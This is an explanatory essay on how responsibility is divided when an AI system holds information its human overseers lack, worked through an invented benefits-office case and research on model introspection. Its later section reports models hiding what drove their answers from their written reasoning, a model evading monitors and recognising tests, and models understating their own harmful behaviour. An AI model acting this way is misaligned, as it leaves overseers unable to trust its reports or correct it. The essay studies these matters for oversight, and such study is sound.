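# Responsibility when an AI system knows more about its own operation than its human overseers

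## Background: overseers, AI systems and the senses of responsibility

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means putting a person, the overseer, in charge of monitoring an AI system, with at least formal power to correct or stop it. Organisations appoint overseers to catch errors, and so that somebody can answer for the errors that get through. Both aims assume that the overseer knows enough about what the system is doing, but often she does not. She cannot inspect the calculation that produces the output, and if the system explains that calculation, she may have no way to check the explanation. Such a difference in what two parties know, or can find out, about the same thing is an epistemic asymmetry. When a system harms someone and its overseer knew less about its operation than her job seemed to require, it is hard to say whom to blame, who owes the victim an explanation and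 who should pay.

In an invented case, a supervisor at a benefits office reviews the work of an AI agent that reads claimants' files, compares them with wage records and recommends whether to continue or stop each payment. She has 300 recommendations to review in an eight-hour day, or 96 seconds for each. Her screen shows the recommendation, a one-line reason and a link to the file, and she can confirm or override. One afternoon she confirms a stop whose stated reason is "income above limit". The agent had treated a single payment of back wages as a monthly salary, so a family that still qualifies for the benefit loses its payments.

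Five parties have a part in this, and each could have known something different.

| Party | Part in the case | What it could have known |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor (the overseer) | Confirmed the stop | That the wages were a one-off, if she had opened the payslip in the file |
| The benefits office (the deployer) | Put the agent to use, appointed the supervisor, set her quota | That 96 seconds is too short to read a file; how often the agent errs, if it had audited a sample |
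| The company that built the agent (the developer, or "provider" in EU law) | Designed and tested the agent | That the agent misreads irregular wages, if its tests had included any |
| The AI agent | Recommended the stop | The payslip was among its inputs; whether it also had some signal that its reading was doubtful is an open matter |
| The family | Lost its income | That the money was back pay |

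Here, the agent "knows" something only in the sense that it has the information and uses it. Nobody asked the family for the decisive fact, which they had all along.

### Five questions about the supervisor

Whether the supervisor is responsible for the family's loss depends on the sense of "responsible". *Hart on Responsibility* lists four senses that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished: role-responsibility, causal responsibility, liability-responsibility and capacity-responsibility. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts Hart's scheme to AI systems and starts with causal responsibility because it is the most general of the four. Under the test the paper favours, a person is a cause of an outcome if her conduct was a necessary part of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for it. The supervisor's click, the agent's recommendation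 and the office's decision to use the agent all meet this test.

Little follows from the fact that a supervisor caused a harm. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, describes a laboratory scientist who stumbles because a fly gets in her eye and breaks a glass tube of toxin, killing several colleagues. She caused the deaths, but she is in a very different position from a scientist who drops the same tube on purpose. People usually want to know more than whether the supervisor caused the harm, and what they want to know divides into five questions.

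One is whether she is blameworthy, that is, a fitting target of blame or resentment. The philosopher P. F. Strawson held in a 1962 essay, discussed at length in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, that resentment responds to the quality of another person's will. People resent an injury done in contempt far more than the same injury done by accident. The family would have good reason to resent a supervisor who saw the payslip and did not care enough to act. This supervisor did not do that, so if she is to blame, it is because she ought to have opened the file, which depends on facts about her day that the family cannot see.

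Answerability is easier to establish. A person is answerable for what happened if others can legitimately demand that she explain and justify it, whether or not she is to blame. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (Duff, 2009), a paper on criminal law, gives the example of a woman who comes home to find her parked car badly damaged and a driver who admits he hit it. She should not blame him yet, because his steering may have failed, but she may expect an explanation and may criticise him if he shrugs and walks off. The benefits supervisor is in the driver's position because she confirmed the stop, and the family may ask her why. *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* (Coeckelbergh, 2019) treats this demand from the people affected as a main reason for wanting explainable AI. The supervisor can account for her click, but she can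 explain the decision only by saying that the system recommended it, so she can give only part of the answer she owes.

Liability is a duty to compensate or to bear a penalty. It is usually a matter of law, and either liability or blame can exist without the other. Duff cites a pollution offence that a person commits even if she could not reasonably have known that she was polluting. He adds that someone who carelessly breaks a vase may deserve blame but still not be guilty of criminal damage, which requires intention or recklessness. Duff himself uses "liability" more broadly, to include being open to moral blame. A legislature could require the benefits office to repay the family without proof of anyone's fault, and the supervisor would then owe nothing, however careless she had been.

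Whether the supervisor is accountable depends on the office's arrangements. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Someone other than the forum may impose those consequences. Many audit bodies and ombudsmen, for example, can only expose a failing and leave it to a parliament to act. Openness alone does not meet Bovens's definition, so publishing the agent's error rate every month would not make anybody accountable for it. The supervisor is accountable to a manager who reviews a sample of her confirmations and can discipline her. She is answerable to the family, but she is not accountable to it or to anyone acting for it unless there is a complaints procedure with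 similar powers.

The last question concerns prospective responsibility, a duty attached to a role to guard against a kind of harm before it happens. It corresponds to what Hart called role-responsibility. Porter and colleagues propose four criteria for assigning such a duty well. The duty should be clear, it should suit the context, the person should have the capabilities and support to perform it, and it should not conflict with her other duties. Their example of a duty that fails is requiring a human to take over a self-driving car instantly. Suppose that reading a benefits file properly takes six minutes. The supervisor could read 80 files in her eight hours, but her quota of 300 would take 30 hours, so the office cannot sensibly give her both the quota and a duty to read every file. It could give her a smaller duty, such as opening the file whenever a claimant's income is irregular,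 but the one-line reason on her screen did not show that this claimant's income was irregular.

A single click can therefore leave the supervisor answerable to the family, accountable only to her manager and liable to nobody, without settling whether she is to blame. Philosophers also use these words in other ways. Gary Watson uses "accountability" for a kind of moral responsibility that involves demands and sanctions but requires no institution, and David Shoemaker ties "answerability" to a person's evaluative judgements.

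### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually name two conditions for blame, each necessary and together sufficient. Under the control condition, a person is to blame only for what she could have influenced. Under the epistemic condition, she is to blame only for what she knew, or should have known, she was doing.

Both go back to Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, written around 350 BC. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, finds the same pair at the centre of Hart's work on punishment. Aristotle wanted to know which acts deserve praise or blame and which deserve pardon. He held that an act is involuntary if it results from compulsion or ignorance. Compulsion means that the origin of the movement lies outside the person, who contributes nothing, as when a wind carries him off. The relevant ignorance is of particulars, meaning what the person is doing, to whom, with what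 instrument, to what end and in what manner. A man who gives someone a drink to save him, and kills him with it, is ignorant in this way. A voluntary act originates in the agent while he is aware of the particular circumstances.

The supervisor's quota does not amount to compulsion. Aristotle discusses sailors who throw their cargo overboard in a storm, which nobody would do for its own sake. He classes such acts as mixed but closer to the voluntary, because the sailors choose them at that moment. A supervisor who confirms quickly because 200 files are waiting makes the same kind of choice. Aristotle allows pardon for someone who gives way under pressure that no human being could withstand, but a daily target exerts much less pressure than that.

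Ignorance is a more promising excuse for the supervisor, because she was mistaken about a particular fact. She thought the family was over the income limit when it was not. But Aristotle calls an act done through ignorance involuntary only if the person regrets it afterwards, so her act would not qualify if she learned what had happened and did not care. He also observes that lawmakers punish people for ignorance that comes from carelessness, because they assume those people could have taken care.

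Modern philosophers have tried to specify more exactly what a person must be aware of to be responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives an example in which John presses a button on a wall and starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, breaking her arm. To be blameworthy, it seems, John must be aware of what he is doing, its moral significance, its consequences and some alternative, although not everyone accepts the last condition. The supervisor meets most of these conditions. She knows that she is stopping a payment and that she could press the other button. She also knows that families who lose a benefit go short. Some philosophers would count this as enough awareness of consequences, because they require only a general belief that someone might come to harm, while others require her to have foreseen the specific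 kind of harm that occurred. But she was not aware that the family still qualified, which made this stop wrong, even though that information was in a file linked from her screen.

Most philosophers treat knowledge and control as distinct conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, a minority regard knowledge as a component of control, and their view has some appeal in cases of oversight. The supervisor can override any payment, and she may even be fairly sure that one of the day's 300 recommendations is mistaken. But as long as she cannot tell which, the override button does not give her power over the mistake. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's influential account of control requires that the process behind a person's action be responsive to reasons. Someone under hypnosis does not meet this requirement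 because he would act the same way whatever reasons there were. The supervisor is able to respond to reasons, but if she never opens files, the payslip makes no difference to what she does, and the effect on the family is much the same as if she could not respond to it.

### Justifications and excuses

Suppose that the supervisor answers the family. She may offer a justification, which denies that the act was wrong, or an excuse, which admits the wrong but denies that she is to blame. J. L. Austin illustrated the difference in *A Plea for Excuses* (1956) with a dropped tea-tray. "An emotional storm was about to break out" is a justification, because it presents dropping the tray as a good thing to have done in the circumstances. "There was a wasp" is an excuse. Duff's driver could likewise justify hitting the parked car by saying that he steered into it to avoid a small boy, or excuse it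 by saying that his well-maintained steering failed.

In the benefits office, the supervisor might offer the justification that hundreds of families were waiting for decisions, the agent was usually right, and going along with it was the best thing to do. She might instead offer the excuse that the payment should never have been stopped but she had no way of knowing that. The difference matters to the family. If the excuse is true, someone has wronged them, even though the supervisor is not at fault. If the justification holds, it is less clear that they have any complaint against her. A good case for relying on the agent in general can also easily be mistaken for a good case for stopping this payment.

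Baron, in *Excuses, Excuses*, notes how hard it has been to agree on what separates the two defences. Austin thought that a person who gives an excuse does not accept full responsibility, or even any. Duff thinks she does accept it, because she admits that she did the damage and must answer for it, and denies only that she was at fault. On his view, she would deny responsibility if she claimed, for example, that another driver hit the car or that an unforeseeable fit had left her unconscious at the wheel. Duff's distinction suits oversight better, because a supervisor who tells the family "I could not have known" is still answering to them.

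### Why oversight is a special role

Blaming anyone for an outcome requires that they had knowledge and control. Drivers and cooks are not hired to meet these conditions, but an overseer is. The office appointed the supervisor so that a person who understands the claim and can stop a bad decision would stand between the agent and the family. An epistemic asymmetry threatens both her knowledge and her control. If she does not know what the agent is doing, she has failed at the job the office appointed her to do, yet her ignorance is also her best excuse for that failure.

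Speed can have a similar effect. Coeckelbergh mentions automated missile defences, which react faster than any human can decide, and airliners, whose pilots cannot always intervene in time when the automation goes wrong. He doubts whether it makes sense to say that humans supervise such systems. Some philosophers go further and argue that autonomous systems create a responsibility gap, in which harm occurs but nobody can fairly be blamed, though others deny this.

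Long before computers, people relied on knowledge that others had and they did not. Aristotle observed that we ask others to help us deliberate on important questions because we distrust our own judgement, and he held that what our friends bring about for us is, in a sense, within our own power. A parliament delegates authority to a minister who knows far more about the department than any member, and in return, as Bovens describes, the minister must report and answer questions. Managers sign off the work of engineers and accountants whose calculations they could not reproduce.

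These older arrangements failed too. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized outside the port of Zeebrugge on 6 March 1987, and nearly 200 people died. As *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* recounts, a crewman had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had not checked them, and the designers had fitted no indicator lights in the captain's cabin, so a captain could sail without knowing the doors were open. Investigators of such a disaster can at least ask each member of the crew what he knew and when. They can ask an AI agent the same question, but it is much less clear how far they could trust its answer.

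## What an AI system can know about itself that its overseers do not

The benefits agent may have no information to give an investigator who asks why it stopped the family's payment. The fact its supervisor lacked could be in the system, known to someone else, or nowhere, and who can be blamed for her ignorance depends on which it is.

### Three ways for the supervisor to be in the dark

Suppose the agent gives each payslip it reads a confidence score and searches for a second wage record whenever the score is low. For this family, the score was low and the agent found no second record, but it recommended the stop anyway. The supervisor's screen showed only "income above limit". The score is system-held information because the agent used it but the supervisor never saw it.

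In a variant of the story, a fault in the employer's payroll program pays the father twice for the same month. The family assumes the extra money is overtime pay, and the employer does not find the fault until the end of the year. The agent reads the wage records correctly and has no sign that anything is wrong. This is shared ignorance, because neither the agent nor any person had the information that would have prevented the mistake.

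In a third version, the developer tested the agent on 500 payslips with lump sums and found that it misread 60 of them. An engineer wrote a report on the errors, but the developer never sent it to the benefits office. People at the developer know about the errors, but the agent's own processing contains no sign of doubt.

The system has information that its overseer lacks only in the case of the confidence score. In the case of the unsent report, people at the developer know something the office does not, and the office has established remedies. It can ask for test results, require disclosure in the contract, sue, or blame the developer for keeping quiet. None of these would have helped with the payroll fault, because nobody had discovered it. A supervisor who protests that "the system knew" is therefore right in only one of the three cases, and in the case of the unsent report she draws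 attention away from the people who did know.

Real cases are usually mixed. In the original one, the family knew that the money was back pay and the supervisor could have opened the payslip with one click, so ignorance was never fully shared. Knowing how often an agent errs is also different from knowing where. The supervisor would have learned from the test report that 12 per cent of lump sums go wrong, which is a good reason to open every file that has one, but the score would have pointed her to this file in particular.

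### Why the workings are hard to see

In 2016, the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy, lack of technical expertise, and the mismatch between large-scale machine learning and human reasoning. The benefits office could face all three. Its contract may keep the developer's test results confidential. Even if the office obtained the agent's code, the supervisor could not read it. The developer's engineers can read the code and look up each of the billions of numbers, called weights, that the agent acquired in training, but they still cannot explain why those numbers produce a stop for this family.

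In *Inscrutable processes*, Ferreira distinguishes secrecy, a political choice that people can reverse, from the opacity that comes with scale. Someone can know how a system learned and how many parameters it has, and still be unable to explain why it decided a particular case as it did. Having built the system does not help much, because its developers wrote the training process but not what came out of it. But they did choose the training data, the target and the system's job, and Ferreira says others can hold them accountable for those choices. A developer that cannot explain the family's stop can still explain why it trained the agent on the payslips of people with steady salaries.

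In the strongest form of opacity, which the philosopher Paul Humphreys calls essential epistemic opacity, a person cannot know all of the elements of a process that bear on knowledge, given the kind of being she is. A process is merely opaque if she does not currently know them all. An accountant could remove the opacity of an unfamiliar bookkeeping program by working through it line by line for a month or so. But if the human mind lacks the capacity to follow billions of weights working together, more time would not remove the opacity of an AI system built from them.

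The word "all" matters because the supervisor did not need to know every relevant element of the agent's calculation. She needed one fact, which was printed on a payslip, or failing that, the 12 per cent figure from the developer's tests. Humans can obtain both however opaque the network is, so "Nobody understands how these systems work" may be a poor answer to the family even if it is true.

### Hidden information and hidden action

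Economists distinguish two problems that arise when one party, the principal, has another, the agent, act on its behalf. With hidden action, the principal cannot observe what the agent does. A fire insurer, for example, cannot see whether a shopkeeper looks after the wiring. With hidden information, the principal may see everything the agent does but lacks something the agent knows. A driver can watch a mechanic replace a gearbox without knowing whether the old one was worn out.

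The supervisor has both problems, because she sees neither which documents the agent opened nor its confidence score. Opening a document leaves a trace, so the office can deal with the hidden action by keeping a log. The log would not contain the score. For the supervisor to learn how doubtful the agent is, the developer has to build a display, the agent has to report its doubt accurately, or somebody has to read it from the agent's inner workings.

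In economic models, the agent exploits the principal's ignorance because their interests differ. The same need not be true in the benefits office. If a designer left the score off the screen, the asymmetry exists without any person or system trying to mislead her.

The supervisor is also an agent, and neither the family nor her manager can see whether she opened the file. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, describes accountability as a way of managing this kind of asymmetry, and notes that a forum can often get the details only if the agent cooperates. Her manager can press her until she admits that she never opened the file. If he then wants to know what the AI agent did with the payslip, he faces what Kun calls a black box, which professionals do not understand either. An AI system that could give a true account of itself would help him a great deal.

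### Do models predict themselves better than outsiders do?

An agent like the one in the benefits office would now run on a large language model, a program that has learned to continue text from vast numbers of examples. Such models describe themselves fluently, but this is weak evidence of self-knowledge because their training text is full of people talking about themselves. Researchers therefore look for what philosophers call privileged access. A model has privileged access to a fact about itself if it can report the fact better than an outsider who has the same public evidence. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which a person can notice without watching her own behaviour, while others have to go by her face, her words or a measurement.

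Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, built the test that most later work adapts. They asked a model to predict its own behaviour, such as the second character of its answer to a given prompt, and then ran the prompt to check. Models not trained for this task did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then trained a model on examples of its own behaviour, trained a different model on the same examples, and had both predict the first model's behaviour on new tasks.

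| Behaviour to predict | Model predicting itself | Other model trained on the same record |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, features of short answers | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o, features of short answers | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |
| Llama 70B, whether it gives up its answer when challenged | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) |

More examples did not close the gap on short answers, since GPT-4o levelled off at about 35 per cent. The self-trained models did no better than simple guessing when the behaviour was long, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. That fits the mechanism Binder and colleagues suggest, in which the model works out internally what it would answer and then reads off the second character. If they are right, the model has no information that others could not get, since, as they point out, anybody can run it and see what it does. The model had no advantage in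 the last row of the table, which is the closest to an overseer's concerns.

Several studies have failed to find privileged access. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that a model may predict itself better than another model does without introspecting, because the two can differ in their training data and built-in leanings. Its experiment, summarised in the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), compared models' judgments of whether a sentence is grammatical with the probabilities they assigned to it. A model's judgments matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

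*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes a standard that suits oversight well. A model counts as introspecting only if its report about itself is more reliable than any an outsider could produce with the same resources or fewer. The paper tests this with temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's wording is. A model asked to write a sentence about elephants can often tell from that sentence whether its temperature was high. But a different model that reads the same prompt and sentence can tell just as well, so the self-report adds no information.

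Results from 2026 are mixed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two models of about eight billion parameters to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers, and neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its own answer helped a third model predict the first model's behaviour more than an outside model's explanation did, even when the outside model was stronger. Part of that advantage may come from a model's access to the reasoning it has just written, though Gemma 3, the only model family in the study without such reasoning, also showed an advantage.

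The supervisor's office would want to know something more practical, such as how often the agent makes mistakes on a certain kind of file. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) comes nearest to testing whether a model can predict that. The researchers measured how 12 models behaved in nine evaluations, covering behaviours such as giving in to pushback, breaking company policy and lying under pressure, and asked the models to predict their own rates. On a scale where 0 is no relation and 1 is a perfect match, the predictions correlated with behaviour at 0.04. The figure rose to 0.24 when the researchers showed the models the exact test questions, and was 0.28 when they asked the same models about "capable AI agents in general". The models' estimates of harmful behaviour were about 15 percentage points lower when the question said "you" than when it asked about AI agents in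 general.

An office that asks its agent how often it misreads lump sums should expect a generic and slightly flattering answer. Blandfort and Pawar got better predictions, at 0.53, by averaging how other models had behaved, without asking the model itself. Even this method failed on a test of whether agents follow policy, where models differ most from one another. An office that wants to know how its own agent handles files will have to test that agent.

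### Can a model detect a change in its own processing?

Registering one's current state is different from predicting one's habits, and a low confidence score is an example of the former. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models could register their current state when he altered their activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer. He recorded a model's activations as it read a request about a word, such as "bread", and subtracted the average activations for other words, which left a pattern representing bread. He then added this pattern to the model's activations while it answered a question about whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. The text the model read contained no clue to the word.

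When a concept was injected at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never claimed to detect one. The injections also did not make the model say "yes" more often to unrelated questions. In one failed trial, where the injected concept was "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and warns that it is unclear how results from such an artificial set-up carry over to ordinary use.

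Others have since repeated the experiment on models with public weights. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two of the largest. At the most favourable layer, one model reported an injection in 54 per cent of coherent trials and the other in 32 per cent, but neither named the right concept in more than 14 per cent at any layer. Three-quarters of the first model's wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then make up what it is. Some of the detections are also doubtful, because under injection the first model claimed in 29 per cent of trials to feel as though it had hands.

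Lindsey's trials were either normal or tampered with, so "someone changed my activations" and "my state is odd" were true in the same trials. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) adds trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushes the model towards a concept. Four open models often classed these as tampering too, even when the instructions explained the difference.

Detection involves more than lucky guessing. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced it in an open model to a two-stage circuit, in which some features respond to the disturbance and switch off others that would otherwise produce a "no". The model uses largely separate mechanisms to name the concept. When the researchers removed the model's trained tendency to refuse requests, detection rose from 11 to 64 per cent and false alarms from 0 to 7 per cent, so the model's ordinary answers had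 understated what it could detect.

*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in another open model. When asked plainly about an injection, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.3 per cent after an injection and 0.2 per cent without one, although its inner layers carried a clear signal that faded just before the output. Adding a background document on how a model might access its earlier states raised the probability to 39.9 per cent after an injection, but only to 0.8 per cent without one. On a larger model from another company, the same document cut accuracy from 75 to 38 per cent.

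An overseer could use a signal that shows only that something is odd, since she could open the file to find out the rest. But she could hardly rely on a signal that comes and goes with the phrasing of the question. It is also far from certain that a misread payslip would trigger it, because injection disturbs a model's processing from outside, while an agent that mistakes back pay for salary may be processing as usual.

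### What written reasoning leaves out

Overseers more often turn to a simpler source, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. This text is called a chain of thought, and a person or another program can read it. Investigators have come to depend on these texts. According to a critic cited by Fortune (2026), they were one of the only ways OpenAI and outside evaluators could reconstruct how OpenAI's models came to attack the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

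A chain of thought helps overseers only if it mentions what drove the answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a 2023 experiment in which the examples in a prompt always had the correct answer in first position. The models picked up the pattern and favoured the first option, but justified their choice on other grounds. In later experiments, researchers planted hints about the answer. The models used the hints but acknowledged this in only a minority of their reasoning traces. People do this too, and the survey cites Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 studies, in which participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes.

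A benefits agent could go wrong in the same way. Suppose it has learned to stop payments whenever a file comes from a certain employer. It might still give a sensible explanation about income limits, and a supervisor who read it would become more confident in the decision without learning why the agent made it.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) for GPT-6 Astra, its newest flagship, reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning roughly that a monitor is less able to tell from its reasoning what it is doing. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. In adversarial tests it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring. It also reports seeing no sign of reasoning concealed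 in innocent-looking text, and says that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods that do not depend on the chain of thought.

A related difficulty is evaluation awareness, in which a model shows signs of recognising that it is being tested. OpenAI's system card for Astra lists this as a limitation of the alignment evaluations. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that the evaluator Apollo Research found such signs in 41.1 per cent of samples when the model reasoned at length. A deployer that buys a system on the strength of its test results therefore cannot be sure that the system will behave the same way in use.

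Forkast, citing the system card, also reports that monitors that look only at Astra's actions do better than they did with Sol. In economists' terms, overseers would then face less hidden action and more hidden information. A benefits office can tolerate this exchange when the harm shows in what the agent does, such as opening files it has no reason to open. The family's case was different because reading a payslip and recommending a stop was the agent's job, so its log would have looked normal.

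### Having, using and reporting information

One may object that a system "knows" things only metaphorically. A filing cabinet can hold the family's payslip without knowing about the back pay listed on it.

An experiment by Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gives the objection some support. They had a model read nine numbered sentences, disturbed its processing of one, and asked it which one. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier outside the model, to identify the disturbed sentence from the model's activations. Early in the model's training, the probe was right 98.3 per cent of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance, 11.1 per cent. By the end of training the model reached 89.6 per cent, though only 37.7 per cent if the disturbance entered at a later layer. The probe did better than chance, at 37 per cent, even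 on an untrained network with random weights. A system can therefore contain information that an instrument can recover and still not know it.

Unlike the cabinet, the agent produces output that depends on what it contains. Anyone with access to the agent can check this by changing "arrears" to "salary" on the payslip and running the case again. If the recommendation changes, the agent used that word. The supervisor's predicament can also be described without the word "know", by saying that the recommendation depended on a score she could not see. "Know" suggests that the agent kept something from her, when a designer may simply have left a field off a screen.

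The metaphor also misleads because it does not distinguish between having information, using it and reporting it. In people, these usually occur together. A clerk who has noticed that a payment is back pay can act on that information and mention it to a colleague. In language models, they do not always occur together. Rubin and colleagues' half-trained model had information that it could not report. The models with planted hints used information without reporting it, and the model that kept answering "apple" reported something that was not there.

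Singh and colleagues would speak of introspection only if the system also represented its own state as a state. They point out that a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some number passes a threshold could be accurate without representing the system's state in this way. An overseer can still use such a report, just as people are right to leave a building when a smoke alarm goes off, even though the alarm does not represent fire.

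How much it matters whether the agent had the information, used it or reported it depends on the question. The supervisor's excuse depends on what she did not know and could have found out, so it does not require the agent to have had any information. For the developer, it may be enough that the agent had the information, if a simple probe or a few reruns would have revealed it. Someone who has to explain the stop to the family needs to know what information the agent used, and a fluent account that leaves it out is worse than none. Reporting matters to a supervisor who wants to open files only when the agent warns her, and on present evidence she would miss many that she ought to open. For the agent itself to be responsible, it may need more than all three, such as some understanding of what losing the money means to a family.

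## When ignorance excuses an overseer

The benefits supervisor can truthfully say that she did not know the family still qualified, and the office and the developer may be able to say the same. Since 2004, philosophers have argued about whether learning machines cause harms for which everybody involved has this excuse. If they do, a family could lose its income through a plain mistake and nobody would be to blame.

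### The argument for a responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) begins with how people ordinarily assign responsibility for machines. An operator who uses a machine as its manual describes is responsible for the results, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine does something the manual doesn't describe. If a candle burns down a house in ordinary use, the householder is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the maker is. The manual transfers control from maker to user by telling the user what the machine will do. A manual cannot do this for a machine that keeps changing its own behaviour after it is sold.

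Matthias imagines a lift in an office tower that learns the building's traffic by trial and error. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting, at considerable cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had altered its own settings since it went into service. Nor did a programmer slip up, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

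1. A person is to blame for a harm only if she could foresee it and had control over whether it happened.
2. When a learning system causes a harm, no human could foresee or control what the system did.
3. Therefore, no human is to blame for the harm.

Matthias thinks giving up such machines is unrealistic, so he concludes that society faces a responsibility gap that its traditional concepts cannot bridge.

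Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, finds a similar gap through a different argument. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It had reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, and a human pilot who did the same would face a war-crimes charge. Sparrow considers blaming the programmers, the commanding officer and the machine itself, and finds none of these answers satisfactory. He argues that the more a system acts on its own ends, the less anyone else can be responsible for what it does. Unlike Matthias, he concludes that armies should not use such weapons, because a just war requires that somebody can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He accepts that any war will include some deaths for which nobody is responsible, but objects to a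 weapon that makes such deaths typical.

Sparrow's point about autonomy does little to excuse the benefits office, whose agent misread a payslip while applying the office's own income limit. Even among people, one person's autonomy does not automatically excuse another. A hospital that keeps employing a surgeon it knows is drunk at work shares the blame for his operations, even though he chooses to perform them. The argument for excusing the supervisor therefore depends on whether anybody could have foreseen or controlled the mistake.

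### Foreseeing this harm and foreseeing harm of this kind

A man whose dog has already bitten two postmen lets it run loose again. He cannot say whom it will bite next, or when, but he is to blame for the third bite because he could foresee that it would bite somebody. Matthias's first premise is therefore false if it means that blame requires foresight of the particular harm. The premise is much more plausible if it requires only foresight of that kind of harm, but then the second premise is often false, because people who build and use learning systems usually have some idea of how they fail. The argument works only if "foresee" means the same thing in both premises, and in most cases neither meaning makes both of them true.

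One of Matthias's own examples is a program that looks for lung cancer in microscope images. Its designers adjusted it so that it would rarely miss a cancer, which meant more false alarms. They knew that some healthy patients would get a frightening diagnosis, but not which ones. Matthias says that the programmer is not responsible if the machine's limits are clearly known beforehand, because society has decided that the benefits outweigh the risks. That is a justification for taking a foreseen risk, and does not depend on anyone's ignorance. Matthias also grants, in a note about the lift, that its manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning.

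How far blame extends depends on how broadly one describes the kind of harm. Nobody foresaw that the agent would mistake this father's back pay for his salary, though anybody could have foreseen that something might go wrong with the machine. A sensible test of a description is whether someone who foresaw the harm in those terms would have known what to do about it. "It misreads irregular income" passes, because the developer would have known what to fix and the supervisor would have known which files to open. "It makes mistakes" gives the supervisor much less guidance, but the office would still have known to audit a sample of decisions, and the audit might have revealed the problem with irregular income.

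Some harms fail even this test. When the employer's payroll program paid the father twice and nobody could tell, no description available that day would have helped. In a doctoral thesis on autonomous systems, Porter (2021) treats unforeseen harms as the threat to the common-sense view that some human is responsible. But a harm that nobody could reasonably have foreseen may simply be an accident. Matthias himself describes a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars by remote control, through a sandstorm and with a 20-minute signal delay, and loses it in a hole. He says nobody is responsible and society bears the cost. It is not obvious why the lack of a culprit should be more troubling if the vehicle had been steering itself.

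The claim that nobody has control seems odd when an overseer has an override button. Matthias rejects the idea of having a human expert verify every diagnosis, because the program was meant for places without one. He adds that if every machine could have an expert controlling it, nobody would need the machine. Sparrow thinks human approval of each attack would avoid the problem for a while, but he expects faster warfare to force humans out of the decision.

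The benefits office has kept a human supervisor but left her too little time to read every file properly. That would take almost four supervisors, and the agent would then save the office much less money. The one supervisor could check any file, but not all of them. She had control over this family's payment but no reason to spend her time on their file instead of someone else's.

### Ignorance for which a person is to blame

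Even if the supervisor could not have known about the mistake when she clicked, she might be to blame for having put herself in that position. In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), the philosopher Holly Smith describes a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyes. He does not know that the dose is dangerous, but he would have known if he had read the latest issue of his medical journal, as he should have. Smith calls his failure to read it a benighting act, because it leaves him ignorant when he later does harm. Any blame he bears for the damage comes from that earlier failure.

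The supervisor would be in the doctor's position if she had skipped a training session on irregular income. The developer's failure to send its test report is different because it left someone else, the office, ignorant. The office has a good excuse, at least if it asked for test results, and the developer is to blame for taking away the office's chance to know.

Michael Zimmerman, in *Moral Responsibility and Ignorance* (1997), and Gideon Rosen, in *Skepticism about Moral Responsibility* (2004), argue that tracing blame back in this way leads much further than people expect. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

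1. A person who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame for it only if she is to blame for her ignorance.
2. She is to blame for her ignorance only if it results from an earlier act or omission for which she is to blame.
3. At that earlier time, either she knew that she was doing wrong or she did not.
4. If she did not, she is to blame for the earlier act only if she is to blame for that ignorance too, and the same reasoning applies again.
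5. So she is to blame only if the chain leads back to something she did while knowing that it was wrong.

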